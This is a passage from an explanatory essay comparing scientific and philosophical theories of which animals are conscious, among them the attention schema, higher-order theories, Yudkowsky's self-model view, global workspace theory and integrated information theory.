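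Fabbro and colleagues conclude that all vertebrates are probably conscious, because they think the primary self and a basic picture of the world are enough, and that the higher levels only enrich experience. The amnesic patient K.C. shows that at least the narrative self isn't necessary. He understood clocks and calendars but couldn't remember events from his own past or imagine his future, and he was still plainly conscious.

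The entries in the core-self column are the least secure. For reptiles, Fabbro and colleagues rely partly on Cabanac's signs of emotion, one of which zebrafish have since shown, and partly on bearded dragons that learned to open a door by watching another do it. Neither is a test of whether a lizard has a sense of owning its body or causing its movements.

### Graziano's attention schema

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks the crucial self-model is a model of attention. Graziano and Webb (2015) explain the idea in *The attention schema theory* with the example of a person looking at an apple.

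Attention is a process in which signals from the apple compete with signals from everything else in view. When the apple's signals win, they have more influence on memory, decisions and movement. So far the brain has a detailed representation of the apple, but no representation of its own attention to it.

Graziano next draws on the engineering principle that a controller works better if it contains a simplified model of the thing it controls. The brain controls the body with the help of such a model, called the body schema. *Consciousness and the attention schema* (Graziano, 2020) describes the part that represents an arm, which covers the arm's shape, how its joints move and what a given command will make it do. It leaves out where the muscles attach and which proteins make them contract, because the brain can move an arm without that information. We can't choose whether to have this model.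 If it is wrong about the arm's starting position, the hand will miss its target. People who can't feel or see their arm have trouble even holding it still.

The brain also needs to control attention, so Graziano expects it to have a model of attention, which he calls the attention schema. This model would represent where attention is, how narrowly it is focused, how quickly it can move and what tends to follow from attending to something, such as being able to react to it and remember it later. It would include nothing about neurons or competing signals.

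If we ask the person about the apple, he can report only what his brain's models contain and what he has learned from books. The model of the apple lets him say that it is red and round, and his model of himself lets him say how tall he is, but neither gives him grounds for saying that he is aware of the apple.

The attention schema describes something inside him, with no physical parts, that takes hold of the apple and enables him to act on it. When his brain links the three models, he has the information he needs to say "I am aware of the apple". The self-model supplies the "I", the visual model supplies the apple, and the attention schema supplies the "am aware of". If we ask what this awareness is made of, he will say that it isn't made of anything, because the attention schema leaves out the physical mechanism of attention.

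By contrast, nobody claims to have an inner sense of the blood flow in their brain. The flow changes all the time, but as far as anyone knows the brain has no model of it that we can draw on when we think or speak.

The theory predicts that people can attend to something without being aware of it, but that their attention will then be less stable, just as an arm is less stable when the body schema is faulty. Graziano and Webb (2017) summarise a test of this in *From Sponge to Human*. A dot flashed on one side of a screen, and people then identified a target on the same side or the other. The faster they identified targets on the dot's side, the more the dot had drawn their attention. Rings that appeared 50 milliseconds after the dot made it invisible, but people could see the dot if the rings appeared after 100 milliseconds.

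When people saw the dot, their attention to it faded gradually over about 600 milliseconds. When they didn't see it, their attention rose higher at around 270 milliseconds and then fell lower by 590. Graziano had predicted this instability. However, the timing of the rings differed between the two conditions and might itself have affected attention. And even if awareness steadies attention, it could do so without being a model of attention.

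Many critics object that the theory explains only why we say we are conscious, not why we are. Graziano replies that the belief in a non-physical inner feeling is what needs explaining, and that the attention schema explains it. He avoids calling consciousness an illusion because the attention schema tracks real attention, just as a body schema tracks a real arm. People who think feelings are more than the content of a model won't accept this reply. For them, finding an attention schema in an animal would at most be evidence that it has experiences.

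### Which animals have an attention schema?

Graziano and Webb expect almost every animal with a nervous system to have some simple form of attention schema. They don't think this is enough for awareness, because the schema must also contain the kind of information that would lead an animal to say it is aware, if it could speak.

They exclude the crab's eye, where neighbouring detectors suppress one another, which sharpens edges. This is a basic form of attention, but it is local and the animal has no model of it. The experiment they cite used *Limulus*, the horseshoe crab, which is closer to spiders than to true crabs. Even in a true crab, how the eye works wouldn't establish what the rest of the nervous system can do.

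On this view, fish and frogs come closer to consciousness. Their midbrains control attention centrally, so they should contain a model of it. But this kind of attention mostly involves turning the eyes, head and body towards things. Graziano and Webb think a model of those movements would be only a precursor of consciousness.

Graziano and Webb credit mammals, birds and reptiles with something most people would recognise as experience. The mammalian cortex can shift attention without moving the eyes, and direct it to memories and emotions as well as objects. A model of this kind of attention would have to describe something less tangible than a turn of the head. Birds and reptiles have a forebrain structure, the wulst, that seems to be related to the cortex. But Graziano and Webb acknowledge that nobody knows what part it plays in controlling attention, and they call extending their theory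 to these animals speculation.

In Literary Hub's *The Octopus an Alien Among Us*, an extract from his 2019 book, Graziano says that a fly dodging a swat probably has central attention, and that an octopus probably has models of its own body, perhaps one for each arm. But he doesn't know whether the octopus is conscious. On his theory, even a rich self-model doesn't make an animal conscious unless it describes the animal as having experiences, and the octopus may have plenty of information about itself without any of that kind.

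### A concept of awareness that the brain learns

Graziano thinks the attention schema evolved to control attention. The researcher Steven Byrnes has a similar idea about what the brain represents, but he thinks ordinary learning can produce this representation.

Byrnes assumes that the cortex is constantly learning to predict the next sensory input. What I see and feel depends partly on what I do, and what I do depends on what I am thinking about. If I am thinking about pencils, I am more likely to look at one, pick one up or mention one. A brain will therefore make better predictions if it can represent whether its owner is thinking about pencils.

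The cortex also has limited capacity. A person can't follow a legal document and try to recall a friend's name at the same moment. Byrnes argues that the learning process captures this limit by forming the concept of a container that can hold any thought, but only one at a time. We call this container "awareness". On his account, we learn to think of an apple as being in awareness much as we learn to think of it as being in a cupboard.

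He doesn't offer this as an explanation of experience itself. His view is close to the strictest of the three positions, because the thought that an apple is on my mind is a thought about my mind.

Byrnes thinks many invertebrates presumably have brains that learn by prediction. He is more confident about octopuses, because they plan flexibly. A self-model would reduce such a brain's prediction errors, but he warns that this doesn't show that the brain has built one, because a learning system can fail to pick up a pattern that would help it. The same caution applies to Graziano's argument from engineering. It gives a good reason to look for an attention schema in a fish or a fly, but an animal may get by without the model an engineer would have given it.

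### Humphrey: only mammals and birds

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey counts fewer animals as conscious. In *Sentience* (2023), he argues that consciousness is either fully there or absent, and he compares its arrival in evolution to waking from sleep. He uses "sentience" to mean phenomenal consciousness in general.

Humphrey's account begins with simple animals that moved in response to a touch or a chemical. The brain monitored its own commands for these reactions, and this gave it information about what was happening at the body's surface and whether it was good or bad. Later the animals no longer needed to react outwardly, and the commands went only to a map of the body inside the brain, where they could feed back on the signals that had caused them. Evolution then shaped these loops into stable patterns of activity, which the animal experiences as sensations. Humphrey thinks these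 sensations give the animal the sense of being a self that exists and matters.

Humphrey thinks this last stage needed warm blood. He notes that nerve signals travel about 5 per cent faster for each extra degree Celsius, and that nerve cells recover correspondingly sooner after firing. If the ancestors of mammals and birds went from a body temperature of 15 degrees to 37, their brain circuits would have run more than twice as fast, which would have made feedback loops easier to sustain. He also suggests that animals gained a stronger sense of being independent agents when their bodies no longer depended on the weather.

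Mammals and birds became warm-blooded separately, so on this account consciousness evolved twice. In his 2023 lecture *How did consciousness evolve?*, Humphrey does not count octopuses and bees as conscious, despite their intelligence. Most scientists in the field disagree with him.

Speed alone can't support such a sharp boundary, because a desert iguana basking in the sun can be warmer than a human. Humphrey answers that the loops also need a constant temperature, or the same colour would feel different from one day to the next. That is possible, but nobody has identified these loops in a human brain, let alone shown that they fail in a lizard whose temperature varies.

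His argument from blindsight is better. In the 1960s he began working with Helen, a monkey whose visual cortex had been removed. Over several years she learned to move around obstacles and pick up food by sight, apparently using her midbrain. Humphrey believes that she saw without visual sensations, and that fish and frogs always see this way. If so, a midbrain model of the world isn't enough for visual experience, and Merker is wrong. But Helen couldn't say what her vision was like, so Humphrey had to infer it from her behaviour and from human patients. Even if he is right about her vision, an animal with no cortex might still feel pain.

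### Why the lines fall in such different places

These theorists all connect experience with some representation of the animal itself, yet they disagree about most of the animal kingdom:

| | What the animal needs | Animals included |
|---|---|---|
| Fabbro and colleagues | A basic map of its body and surroundings | All vertebrates |
| Graziano and Webb | A model that describes its attention as awareness | Mammals, birds and probably reptiles |
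| Humphrey | Stable feedback loops that produce sensations and a sense of self | Mammals and birds |

If an efference copy counts as a self-model, the line moves much further out and takes in flies and probably crabs.

Humphrey disagrees with the others about reptiles mainly because he is looking for something different, so he could accept everything they say about the lizard forebrain and still exclude lizards. The claim that experience needs a self-model therefore settles very little until we know what the model must represent and why representing it should bring experience. For example, an octopus could have an excellent model of its arms but none of its attention, and a fish could monitor its own body chemistry without having either model.

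The theorists also fill gaps in the evidence differently. Graziano reasons from related brain structures, which helps with birds and reptiles but is of little use for octopuses. Humphrey starts from a physical trait that mammals and birds share. Neither approach directly tests whether an animal has the self-model in question.

### Experience without a self

Some people report experiences without a sense of self, which is surprising if experience needs a model of the self. People who take high doses of psilocybin or LSD sometimes say that their sense of self dissolved while experience continued. Some experienced meditators describe awareness with no thoughts, no sense of having a body and no feeling of being anyone. In *The Elephant and the Blind* (2024), Metzinger draws on more than 500 such reports and argues that the simplest kind of experience involves no sense of self.

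"Loss of self" can mean several things, however. Raphaël Millière and colleagues argued in 2018 that meditation and psychedelics can disturb different aspects of self-consciousness, some involving one's life story and others one's body. Someone who forgets their name and history may still feel located somewhere. Reports of a complete loss are harder to dismiss, but they come from memory, and a person who says "I had an experience in which there was no I" has somehow stored the episode as part of their own past.

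Defenders can also reply that a minimal self-model remains even when people don't notice it. A meditator who feels no body still sits upright, which requires some representation of posture. Graziano can add that his theory separates the model of the self from the model of attention, so a person could lose the first and still be aware through the second.

These replies are reasonable, but they greatly weaken the original argument that the world must appear to a represented subject. They allow a self-model so minimal that the subject has no sense of being anyone, which leaves only a claim about what the brain needs in the background. A crab that keeps its balance and allows for its own movements might well meet that requirement.

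## The view that only reflective minds are conscious

People who hold the strictest of the three positions say that an animal needs much more than the ability to keep its balance to be conscious. They think a crab looking at a dark crevice experiences nothing unless it is also aware, in some way, of seeing the crevice. Most of them defend a higher-order theory.

Most psychologists accept that humans perceive and want many things without being aware of it. The view that only reflective minds are conscious starts from this idea, though it sounds extreme when applied to a dog with a broken leg.

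### The higher-order argument

In a masking experiment, one image stops people from noticing another, as the rings did with the dot in the test of Graziano's theory. If the hidden image is a word, it can still influence what people do next. Patients with blindsight also use visual information while denying that they see anything. The philosopher David Rosenthal (2025), in *Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness*, concludes that a mental state isn't conscious if the person is wholly unaware of being in it. The argument from there is short:

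1. A mental state is conscious only if the subject is aware of being in it.
2. To be aware of being in a state, the subject must have a further mental state that represents it.
3. So a creature that can't form such representations has no conscious states.

The further state doesn't itself have to be conscious, so the argument doesn't require an endless series of further states. Rosenthal holds that when you look at a tomato, you also have a thought that you are seeing something red, though you rarely notice this thought.

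Phenomenologists would reject the second premise, because they think every experience already includes an awareness of itself. The first premise is more important for animals. In 2011 Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett defended something close to it by imagining a patient whose surgeon cuts off his access to the colour-processing part of his brain but leaves the activity there intact. The patient says an apple looks grey, but scientists who can see the activity insist that he is consciously seeing red. It is hard to see what would justify them in overruling him.

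However, the patient has an opinion about how the apple looks, and it contradicts theirs. The example tells us little about a fish that has no opinions about its own vision, because there is no such disagreement in the fish's case.

The masking experiments also have another explanation. Rosenthal accepts that masked words produce weaker signals in the brain than words people notice. Perhaps a perception is conscious when its signal is strong enough or spreads far enough, and awareness of having the perception is just one of the usual results.

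Critics also ask why representing a mental state should make it conscious. If I become aware of a rock, the rock doesn't start to feel anything, so why should an unfelt pain start to hurt when I become aware of it? Rosenthal can answer that the pain itself doesn't change, but my mental life now appears to me differently, and he thinks consciousness is a matter of how one's mental life appears. People who think a pain can hurt before its owner has any thought about it won't accept this.

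### How much does an animal have to represent?

In *Brute Experience* (1989), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that animals' experiences are all non-conscious, and that their pains therefore give us no reason for sympathy. In his later version of the theory, a perception is conscious if it is available to a system that can form thoughts about experiences. Such thoughts require concepts such as *looks* or *seems*, which an animal could use to think that something looks red but might not be. He thought that few animals besides humans had these concepts, and that chimpanzees were among the more likely exceptions. He has since abandoned this theory and now thinks there may be no fact of the matter about whether animals are conscious.

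Rosenthal also thinks consciousness requires thoughts, but he thinks very many animals have the right kind. He starts with babies, who have to learn that their mother's face goes with her voice. Neither sight nor hearing can represent this link by itself, so Rosenthal thinks the baby must have a simple thought that one sort of sensation goes with another. On his view, that thought makes the sensations conscious because it is about them. Animals have to learn the same kind of link, so he expects many of their sensations to be conscious too.

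One could object that the baby is linking two things in the world, a face and a voice, rather than two sensations. Rosenthal replies that the baby has access to the face and the voice only through its sensations. That is true, but it doesn't follow that the baby is thinking about the sensations. Even if I can see a distant ship only through a telescope, I can learn about the ship without thinking about the telescope.

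If Rosenthal's argument works, it also covers some fish and insects. Elephantnose fish find objects by sensing distortions in a weak electric field, and can use this sense to recognise an object they have previously only seen. Bumblebees can recognise by touch a shape they have only seen. Rosenthal could say that these animals merely associate two signals, but he would then have to show that a rat or a baby does more.

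Rosenthal is stricter about thoughts than about perceptions. He thinks children become aware of their thoughts by learning to talk about them. Adults tell a child what she is thinking, and she learns that when she feels inclined to say "it's raining", she can also say "I think it's raining". Eventually she is aware of the thought without noticing any inclination to speak. Rosenthal doubts that this awareness could arise in any other way, so he thinks a monkey can consciously see a snake but can't consciously think that the snake is dangerous.

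The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, author of *In Consciousness We Trust* (2022), requires much less for consciousness. Visual parts of the brain become active both when we see an apple and when we imagine one, and some of their activity is just noise. The brain therefore has to distinguish the activity that reflects the world right now from the rest. Lau thinks a mechanism, probably in the human prefrontal cortex, does this automatically. If it classifies a signal as a reliable sign of the world, we have the experience of seeing. On this view, a signal in blindsight can guide a guess even though the mechanism has classified it as unreliable.

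Lau's theory counts as higher-order because the mechanism it proposes represents another state of the brain. But the mechanism doesn't need a concept of seeing, and the animal doesn't have to think about anything. On this theory, whether an animal is conscious depends on whether its brain has to tell perception apart from imagination or noise, and has a mechanism for doing so.

Rats may well have a mechanism for telling perception from imagination. The psychologist Edward Tolman noticed that rats sometimes pause in a maze as if considering the options, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that modern recordings from rats' brains support the idea that they simulate alternative courses of action. A rat that did this with the circuits it uses to perceive the maze would need a way to tell a simulated corridor from a real one. We know less about whether fish imagine anything. They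 must separate signals from noise, but if any filter for noise counts, Lau's theory would imply that almost every animal with a brain is conscious.

| | What the animal needs | Monkeys | Rats | Fishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carruthers's earlier view | Concepts of experience | Probably not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| Rosenthal | Thoughts about its sensations | Conscious sensations | Probably conscious sensations | Possibly conscious sensations |
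| Lau | An automatic check on perceptual signals | Probably conscious | Plausibly conscious | Unclear |

The entries for rats and fishes are inferences from the theories, and a defender of any of these theories could dispute the details. Still, someone can accept a higher-order theory and also think that most mammals are conscious.

### A test with monkeys

Rosenthal thinks experiments can show that some monkeys see consciously. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested three macaques that had lost the visual cortex on the left side of the brain and so had blindsight in the right half of their visual field. The monkeys had to touch the place on a screen where a target appeared. In some trials they could instead touch a spot that meant "no target".

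When the target appeared in the blind half, the monkeys touched the "no target" spot if they had that option. If they didn't, they often touched the correct place. They never chose "no target" when the target appeared in the normal half. Human patients with blindsight behave similarly. Rosenthal infers that the monkeys saw unconsciously in the blind half and consciously in the normal half.

The first inference is better than the second. A monkey could choose "no target" when its visual signal is weak and touch the target when it is strong, without either signal being conscious. Rosenthal raises a similar objection to Birch's suggestion that conscious perception makes some kinds of behaviour easier, saying that the difference in behaviour might come from the strength of the signal. Matching signal strength in the two halves of the test would make it more convincing.

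He also suggests using change blindness, the failure to notice an obvious change in a scene, which occurs in people, chimpanzees and pigeons. If a pigeon indicated that nothing had changed but its behaviour still reflected the change, it would have perceived the change unconsciously. Experimenters could compare these trials with ones in which the pigeon indicated that it had seen the change.

### LeDoux and the three grades of consciousness

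The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux spent decades studying how rats respond to threats. He argues that the circuits that make a rat freeze, which he calls defensive survival circuits, are not the ones that make a person feel afraid. He thinks defensive survival circuits can work without any conscious experience in both rats and humans.

Many readers take him to deny that other animals feel anything. The magazine Nautilus introduced an interview with him by explaining that the conscious feelings he writes about "belong to humans alone". That is roughly right about fear in LeDoux's sense of the word, but he doesn't deny all experience to other mammals. He uses three grades of consciousness that the psychologist Endel Tulving proposed in 1985. A person who meets a growling dog might have all three:

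| Grade | What it involves | The person with the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Anoetic ("not knowing") | A feeling in the present, without knowledge of what it is about | Feels tense and uneasy |
| Noetic ("knowing") | Awareness of facts and objects, including absent ones | Knows that this is a dog and that dogs bite |
| Autonoetic ("self-knowing") | Awareness of oneself as someone with a past and a future | Remembers being bitten and realises that it could happen to her again |

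The amnesic patient K.C. had lost the autonoetic grade but kept the noetic one. LeDoux thinks the autonoetic grade may be unique to humans. He allows that other mammals may have anoetic and some form of noetic experience. Monkeys and apes may have a richer noetic form than rats, he allows, because they have areas of prefrontal cortex that rats lack. When he says that a rat doesn't feel fear, he means that it doesn't have the thought that *it* is in danger, though it may still feel something as it freezes.

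According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also treats verbal report as the gold standard of evidence and warns against relying on "nonverbal behavioral guesstimates". This is a reason to doubt that we know what a rat feels, but not a reason to think it feels nothing.

Anoetic experience is hard to reconcile with the higher-order theory that LeDoux also defends. If the uneasy person doesn't represent her unease at all, the theory implies that it isn't conscious. LeDoux could say that even this feeling involves a very simple higher-order representation, but that would make it harder to explain why a fish couldn't have one.

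### Yudkowsky's view, and what others say it is

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for his warnings about AI, thinks chickens have no experiences and newborn babies probably have none either. He hasn't published a full account of his theory, so readers have to piece it together from essays, short posts and the explanations of people who know him.

In a 2008 essay on philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly as we do but feel nothing, he argued that consciousness must be part of what causes us to talk about it. In 2014 he wrote on Facebook that a pig grunting with satisfaction isn't having a simpler version of our pleasure, and that it lacks most of the reflective machinery needed for there to be someone who enjoys it. He compared the pig to a simple artificial neural network that adjusts itself after an error. He argued that we don't expect the network to feel pain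 because we don't imagine anyone inside it who could feel the adjustment.

*I Really Don’t Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky’s Position on Consciousness*, by the blogger Jemist, quotes a later statement of the same idea. In it, Yudkowsky says that even very simple processes will feel like something if they belong to a system that is "self-modely enough to feel like there's a thing happening" to it. He also says he would be as shocked to learn that newborns are sentient as to find fairies in the garden. *Eliezer Yudkowsky Thinks Chickens (and Babies) Aren’t Conscious and I Know Why*, by Rival Voices, quotes him as saying in 2015 that a sentient newborn would surprise him more than a sentient cow.

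The fullest account of Yudkowsky's reasoning comes from his colleague Nate Soares, who replied to Jemist and labelled parts of the reply as his own model of Yudkowsky. In Soares's reconstruction, the concept of consciousness may be confused, so before asking what consciousness is, we should ask what happens in people's brains that makes them talk about the redness of red or wonder whether other people see the same colours. If we understood this well enough to build something that said such things for the same reasons, we could work out which part of the process deserves the name "consciousness" and then check whether chickens have it.

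Soares says Yudkowsky has a long list of things the process has to do, and that the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognises itself in a mirror, is a decent proxy for at least one of them. He compares Yudkowsky to someone who opens the back of a watch, sees gears, and knows one way gears could move the hands as we observe. Such a person could reasonably be confident without taking the whole watch apart.

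Jemist takes Yudkowsky to mean that a self-model is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Rob Bensinger, another colleague, says Yudkowsky claims only that it is necessary.

Looking for the causes of our talk about experience is a sensible way to start, and Graziano does much the same with the attention schema. But Yudkowsky hasn't published his list of these causes, so nobody else can check it. He also needs a further step to exclude chickens, because some parts of the process might produce the feeling while others might only enable us to talk about it. A chicken could have the parts that produce feeling without the parts that enable talk, and Yudkowsky's public statements don't rule this out.

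Bensinger's own view is different and less confident. In *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness*, he describes consciousness as a complicated process that nobody understands, and concludes that we should be unsure whether chickens are conscious. He also doubts that a conscious chicken would necessarily suffer when injured. We know how to build simple systems that detect damage and learn to avoid it, so he thinks consciousness probably evolved for some other function and might not be connected to damage in a chicken. He points out that human suffering depends heavily on how people think about their situation, and that hypnosis can help with pain. He takes this as a sign that suffering is complex and may be rare in other animals.

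Eli Tyre, who argued with him about this, would be very surprised if humans and chickens were both conscious but only humans were conscious of pain. Bensinger says he would probably bet the same way, though without much confidence. Tyre seems to have the better argument. Thinking can make pain better or worse, but that doesn't show that thinking creates it.

### Does illusionism exclude animals?

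Illusionism can seem to support Yudkowsky's conclusion. Illusionists deny that experiences have qualities that only the subject could ever know, though many philosophers think they do. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) says that pain is real but consists of a very complex set of bodily, mental and behavioural reactions to harm. He suspects that our brains monitor these reactions and represent them in simplified form, which leads us to believe that there is also an inner awfulness separate from them.

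One could argue that if the inner awfulness is an illusion created by self-monitoring, then an animal that doesn't monitor itself doesn't even have the illusion. It would react to injury, but nothing would seem awful to it.

Frankish doesn't accept this argument. He says consciousness consists in the reactions that the brain monitors, and that monitoring them only inclines us to believe they have some further quality. A fish could therefore have what matters in pain without our mistaken belief about it. This is also why he denies that illusionism is a higher-order theory. Dung (2022), in *Does illusionism imply skepticism of animal consciousness?*, likewise argues that illusionism and scepticism about animals are independent. Frankish doesn't think humans or fish have phenomenal consciousness as many philosophers understand it, so for him the question is whether the fish's reactions are enough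 like ours.

Dennett's view is harder to classify, but Rosenthal reads him as concluding that other animals are probably never in conscious mental states. On this reading, Dennett thinks a state is conscious because of its effects, above all on what the subject can report. Animals can't report in words, and if we train a monkey to press a button instead, the press may be a conditioned response to an unconscious state.

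Others read Dennett as a gradualist who doubted that animals reflect on their experiences but accepted that they have simpler forms of consciousness. Dennett wrote about animals over several decades and may not have been consistent. But even on Rosenthal's reading, the conclusion depends on Dennett's claim about reports and other effects, which he could have dropped while remaining an illusionist.

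### Babies and people who are absorbed in something

Few people believe that newborn babies feel nothing, yet babies almost certainly have no concept of an experience. Until they are about four, children usually can't pass standard tests of whether they understand that beliefs can be false. If consciousness required that much understanding of minds, most three-year-olds wouldn't be conscious, which is very hard to believe.

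Higher-order theorists can avoid this by setting a lower requirement for consciousness. The simple thoughts about sights and sounds that Rosenthal requires could begin in infancy, and an automatic check like the one Lau proposes requires no understanding of minds. Yudkowsky instead accepts that newborns probably feel nothing. He says he would still be very averse to anyone causing a newborn pain, because it might worsen the child's later experiences.

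Doctors have acted on similar beliefs. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no pain relief. In 1987 K. J. S. Anand and colleagues found that premature babies who received a strong painkiller during surgery had smaller hormonal stress responses and fewer complications afterwards. Yudkowsky could accept this result, since a body can respond to injury without any experience. Our conviction that babies feel pain should still count against his theory, though not decisively, because babies can't tell us what they feel and nobody remembers being a baby.

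Adults sometimes become so absorbed in climbing or playing music that they stop thinking about themselves. Most people would say that a climber in this state is having especially vivid experiences, but Yudkowsky isn't sure that she is having any. He even takes seriously the possibility that he is conscious only when he wonders whether he is.

Rival Voices compares experience to the light in a refrigerator. Most people think experience is like a light that is on whether or not anyone opens the door. Yudkowsky thinks the light comes on only when you open the door, and you wrongly conclude that it was on all along. In Block's pneumatic drill example, his view implies that you didn't consciously hear the noise until you noticed it at noon. A stored trace of the noise then made it seem that you had been experiencing it for some time.

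This view is hard to refute. We could interrupt the climber at random and ask what she was experiencing just before, but our question would make her reflect. She might be remembering an experience, or she might be turning stored information into an experience for the first time. If the second is true, though, she is wrong about nearly all of her waking life, and we would need a strong reason to believe that.

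Most higher-order theorists don't have to claim that consciousness requires active reflection. On Rosenthal's theory, the climber can have thoughts about what she sees without noticing those thoughts, so she can be conscious without reflecting on her experience. Carruthers's earlier view required only that she be able to think about her experiences. Absorbed states are therefore a problem mainly for those who require active reflection.

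### Reports of experience and experience itself

The most general objection to this approach is that it confuses having an experience with being able to report one. Rosenthal makes a version of this objection to Dennett. We don't report or even remember most of our conscious states, so he thinks reports can only be evidence that a state is conscious. They are good evidence because someone who says "I see a light" expresses an awareness of seeing it. Soares makes a similar distinction on Yudkowsky's behalf, saying that an explanation of consciousness should account for why humans talk about the redness of red, but it doesn't follow that everything conscious must talk that way.

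These replies separate experience from speech, but not from the awareness that speech expresses. Researchers usually decide which human states are conscious by asking people, and a person has to be aware of a state to answer yes. So every state researchers classify as conscious this way is one the person was aware of, whether that awareness is needed for experience or only for reporting it.

If there are experiences that their subjects don't represent in any way, as there might be in fish or newborn babies, reports can't reveal them. Concluding from reports that there are no such experiences may be like the mistake of a scientist described by the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who fishes with a net with two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. But people who believe in such experiences can't point to anyone who reports having one, so the first premise of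 the higher-order argument is very hard to test in either direction.

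## Views that use other criteria: broadcast, integration, cortex and open-ended learning

Global workspace theory develops the idea that a perception is conscious when its signal spreads far enough through the brain. Three other approaches also use criteria that have little to do with self-models. One asks how far the parts of a brain work as a single whole, one asks whether the brain has a cortex or something equivalent, and one asks how freely the animal can learn. They give different answers about which animals are conscious:

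| | Crabs | Insects | Fishes | Birds | Mammals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly | Probably | Very probably |
| Integrated information | Probably, to some degree | Probably, to some degree | Probably, to some degree | Probably, to some degree | Yes |
| Cortex or equivalent | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open-ended learning | Too little evidence | Probably, at least bees and fruit flies | Probably | Probably | Probably |

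The entries for crabs are mostly inferences from the theories.

### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later worked out how neurons might implement it. A brain has many specialised systems working at the same time, for example on colours, sounds or the position of a limb. Most of their activity stays local and soon fades, but sometimes a signal sets off a process called ignition. Neurons with long connections suddenly carry the signal across the brain, suppress competing signals and send activity back to the signal's source, which keeps it going. Systems for memory, planning, decisions and speech can then all use the same information. According to the theory, this broadcast makes the information conscious.

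When a crab smells a bream, the smell might only trigger a fixed escape movement. If the crab's brain broadcasts the smell, the crab could also use it to stop eating, pick another route and avoid the place the next day.

The evidence for broadcasting in humans is fairly good. Masking experiments let researchers compare brain activity when people report seeing an image with brain activity when they don't. Birch notes that philosophers tend to doubt the link between broadcasting and experience more than they doubt that broadcasting happens. Suppose a pneumatic drill has been running for a while, but you only notice it at noon. Anyone who thinks you experienced the drill before then believes that some experiences occur outside the workspace.

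In 2014 Dehaene wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if all mammals, and probably many birds and fish, had evolved the same sort of workspace, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness*. He was guessing what experiments would find, and the guess doesn't specify what counts as the same sort of workspace.

In an adult human, the workspace sends information to systems for memory, decisions, speech and understanding other people's minds. Birch asks how many of these systems we could remove before consciousness disappeared. Requiring all of them would limit consciousness to humans, while requiring only some form of broadcast would extend it to a very simple robot. We couldn't draw the line between these extremes without already knowing which animals and which brain-damaged patients are conscious.

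Carruthers now defends a workspace theory, which is why he doubts that there is a fact of the matter about whether animals are conscious. Birch replies in *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* (2020) that consciousness might depend on a core broadcasting mechanism, in which case the question could have a definite answer for at least some animals. That is possible, but nobody has shown which part of the human workspace is this core mechanism.

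Zacks and Jablonka (2023), in *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, describe a possible minimal workspace in fish. They think its hub is the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian hippocampus, which is important for remembering events. This region receives information from all the main senses and from systems that register what is good or bad for the fish. Most of what the upper forebrain contributes to behaviour has to pass through it, and only a few of its neurons are active at once, so it could act as the bottleneck the theory requires.

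However, Zacks and Jablonka know of no study that has looked for ignition in fish. They argue from how the fish brain is wired, which doesn't show that the wiring does what the theory requires. The evidence is better for crows, which have a forebrain region that can hold what the bird has just seen until it needs to act. Researchers have hardly begun to apply the theory to insects. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) lists both this theory and integrated information theory as ones that future work on insects might use.

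### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory, which starts from experience and works back to the brain. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, list features they think every experience has, and ask what a physical system must be like to produce them. One feature is unity. When you see the word HONEYMOON, you don't have one experience of HONEY and a separate one of MOON. They infer that the physical basis of an experience must also be a whole we can't divide into independent parts.

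The theory measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, we calculate Φ by cutting a system in two where the cut makes the least difference, then working out how much less we can infer about its past and future states from its present state.

Suppose two cells each switch to whatever state the other was in a moment ago. If the first is on and the second is off, we know they are about to swap. If we cut either connection, we can no longer predict what one of the cells will do, so Φ is above zero. Now suppose each cell copies its own previous state. Separating the cells changes nothing, so Φ for the pair is zero. On this theory, only the first pair could have a trace of experience as a pair.

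Tononi and Koch accept that even a light sensor connected to a memory element could have a tiny amount of experience. They compare it to matter one degree above absolute zero, which still contains some heat. On their view, an animal doesn't need a model of the world or of itself to be conscious. A jellyfish or a nematode worm could have some experience, and consciousness should be common among animals, though in very different amounts.

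The theory also implies that two creatures could behave alike even if only one of them were conscious. A network in which signals only travel forwards has a Φ of zero, but a large enough one can respond in nearly the same way as a network with feedback. Tononi and Koch still think behaviour is a good first guide for animals that evolved by natural selection, but on their theory consciousness depends on how the nervous system is connected.

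Their best evidence for this is the cerebellum, at the back of the human brain. It contains about four-fifths of our neurons, yet people who lose most of it have slurred speech and an unsteady walk but report no loss of consciousness. On their theory, this is because the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently. The number of neurons in a brain is therefore a poor guide to whether the animal is conscious. A bee has far fewer neurons than we do, but they form feedback circuits up to ten times as dense as those in the mammalian cortex. Even so, Tononi and Koch don't know whether the middle of a bee's brain is organised more like our cortex or our cerebellum.

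Calculating Φ would settle the question if the theory is right, but nobody can do this for a real animal. We would have to know how the nervous system would behave from every state it could be in, and then compare all the possible ways to divide it. The 302 neurons of *C. elegans* can be divided into two groups in about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

As a practical substitute in humans, researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measure how complex the resulting electrical activity is. By 2015, complexity had been high in every conscious person they had tested, and it dropped in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia. This is useful for patients who can't respond, but we can interpret the scores only because other people have told us when they were conscious, which crabs can't do. The result also fits other theories, since a workspace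 that broadcasts information should produce complex activity too.

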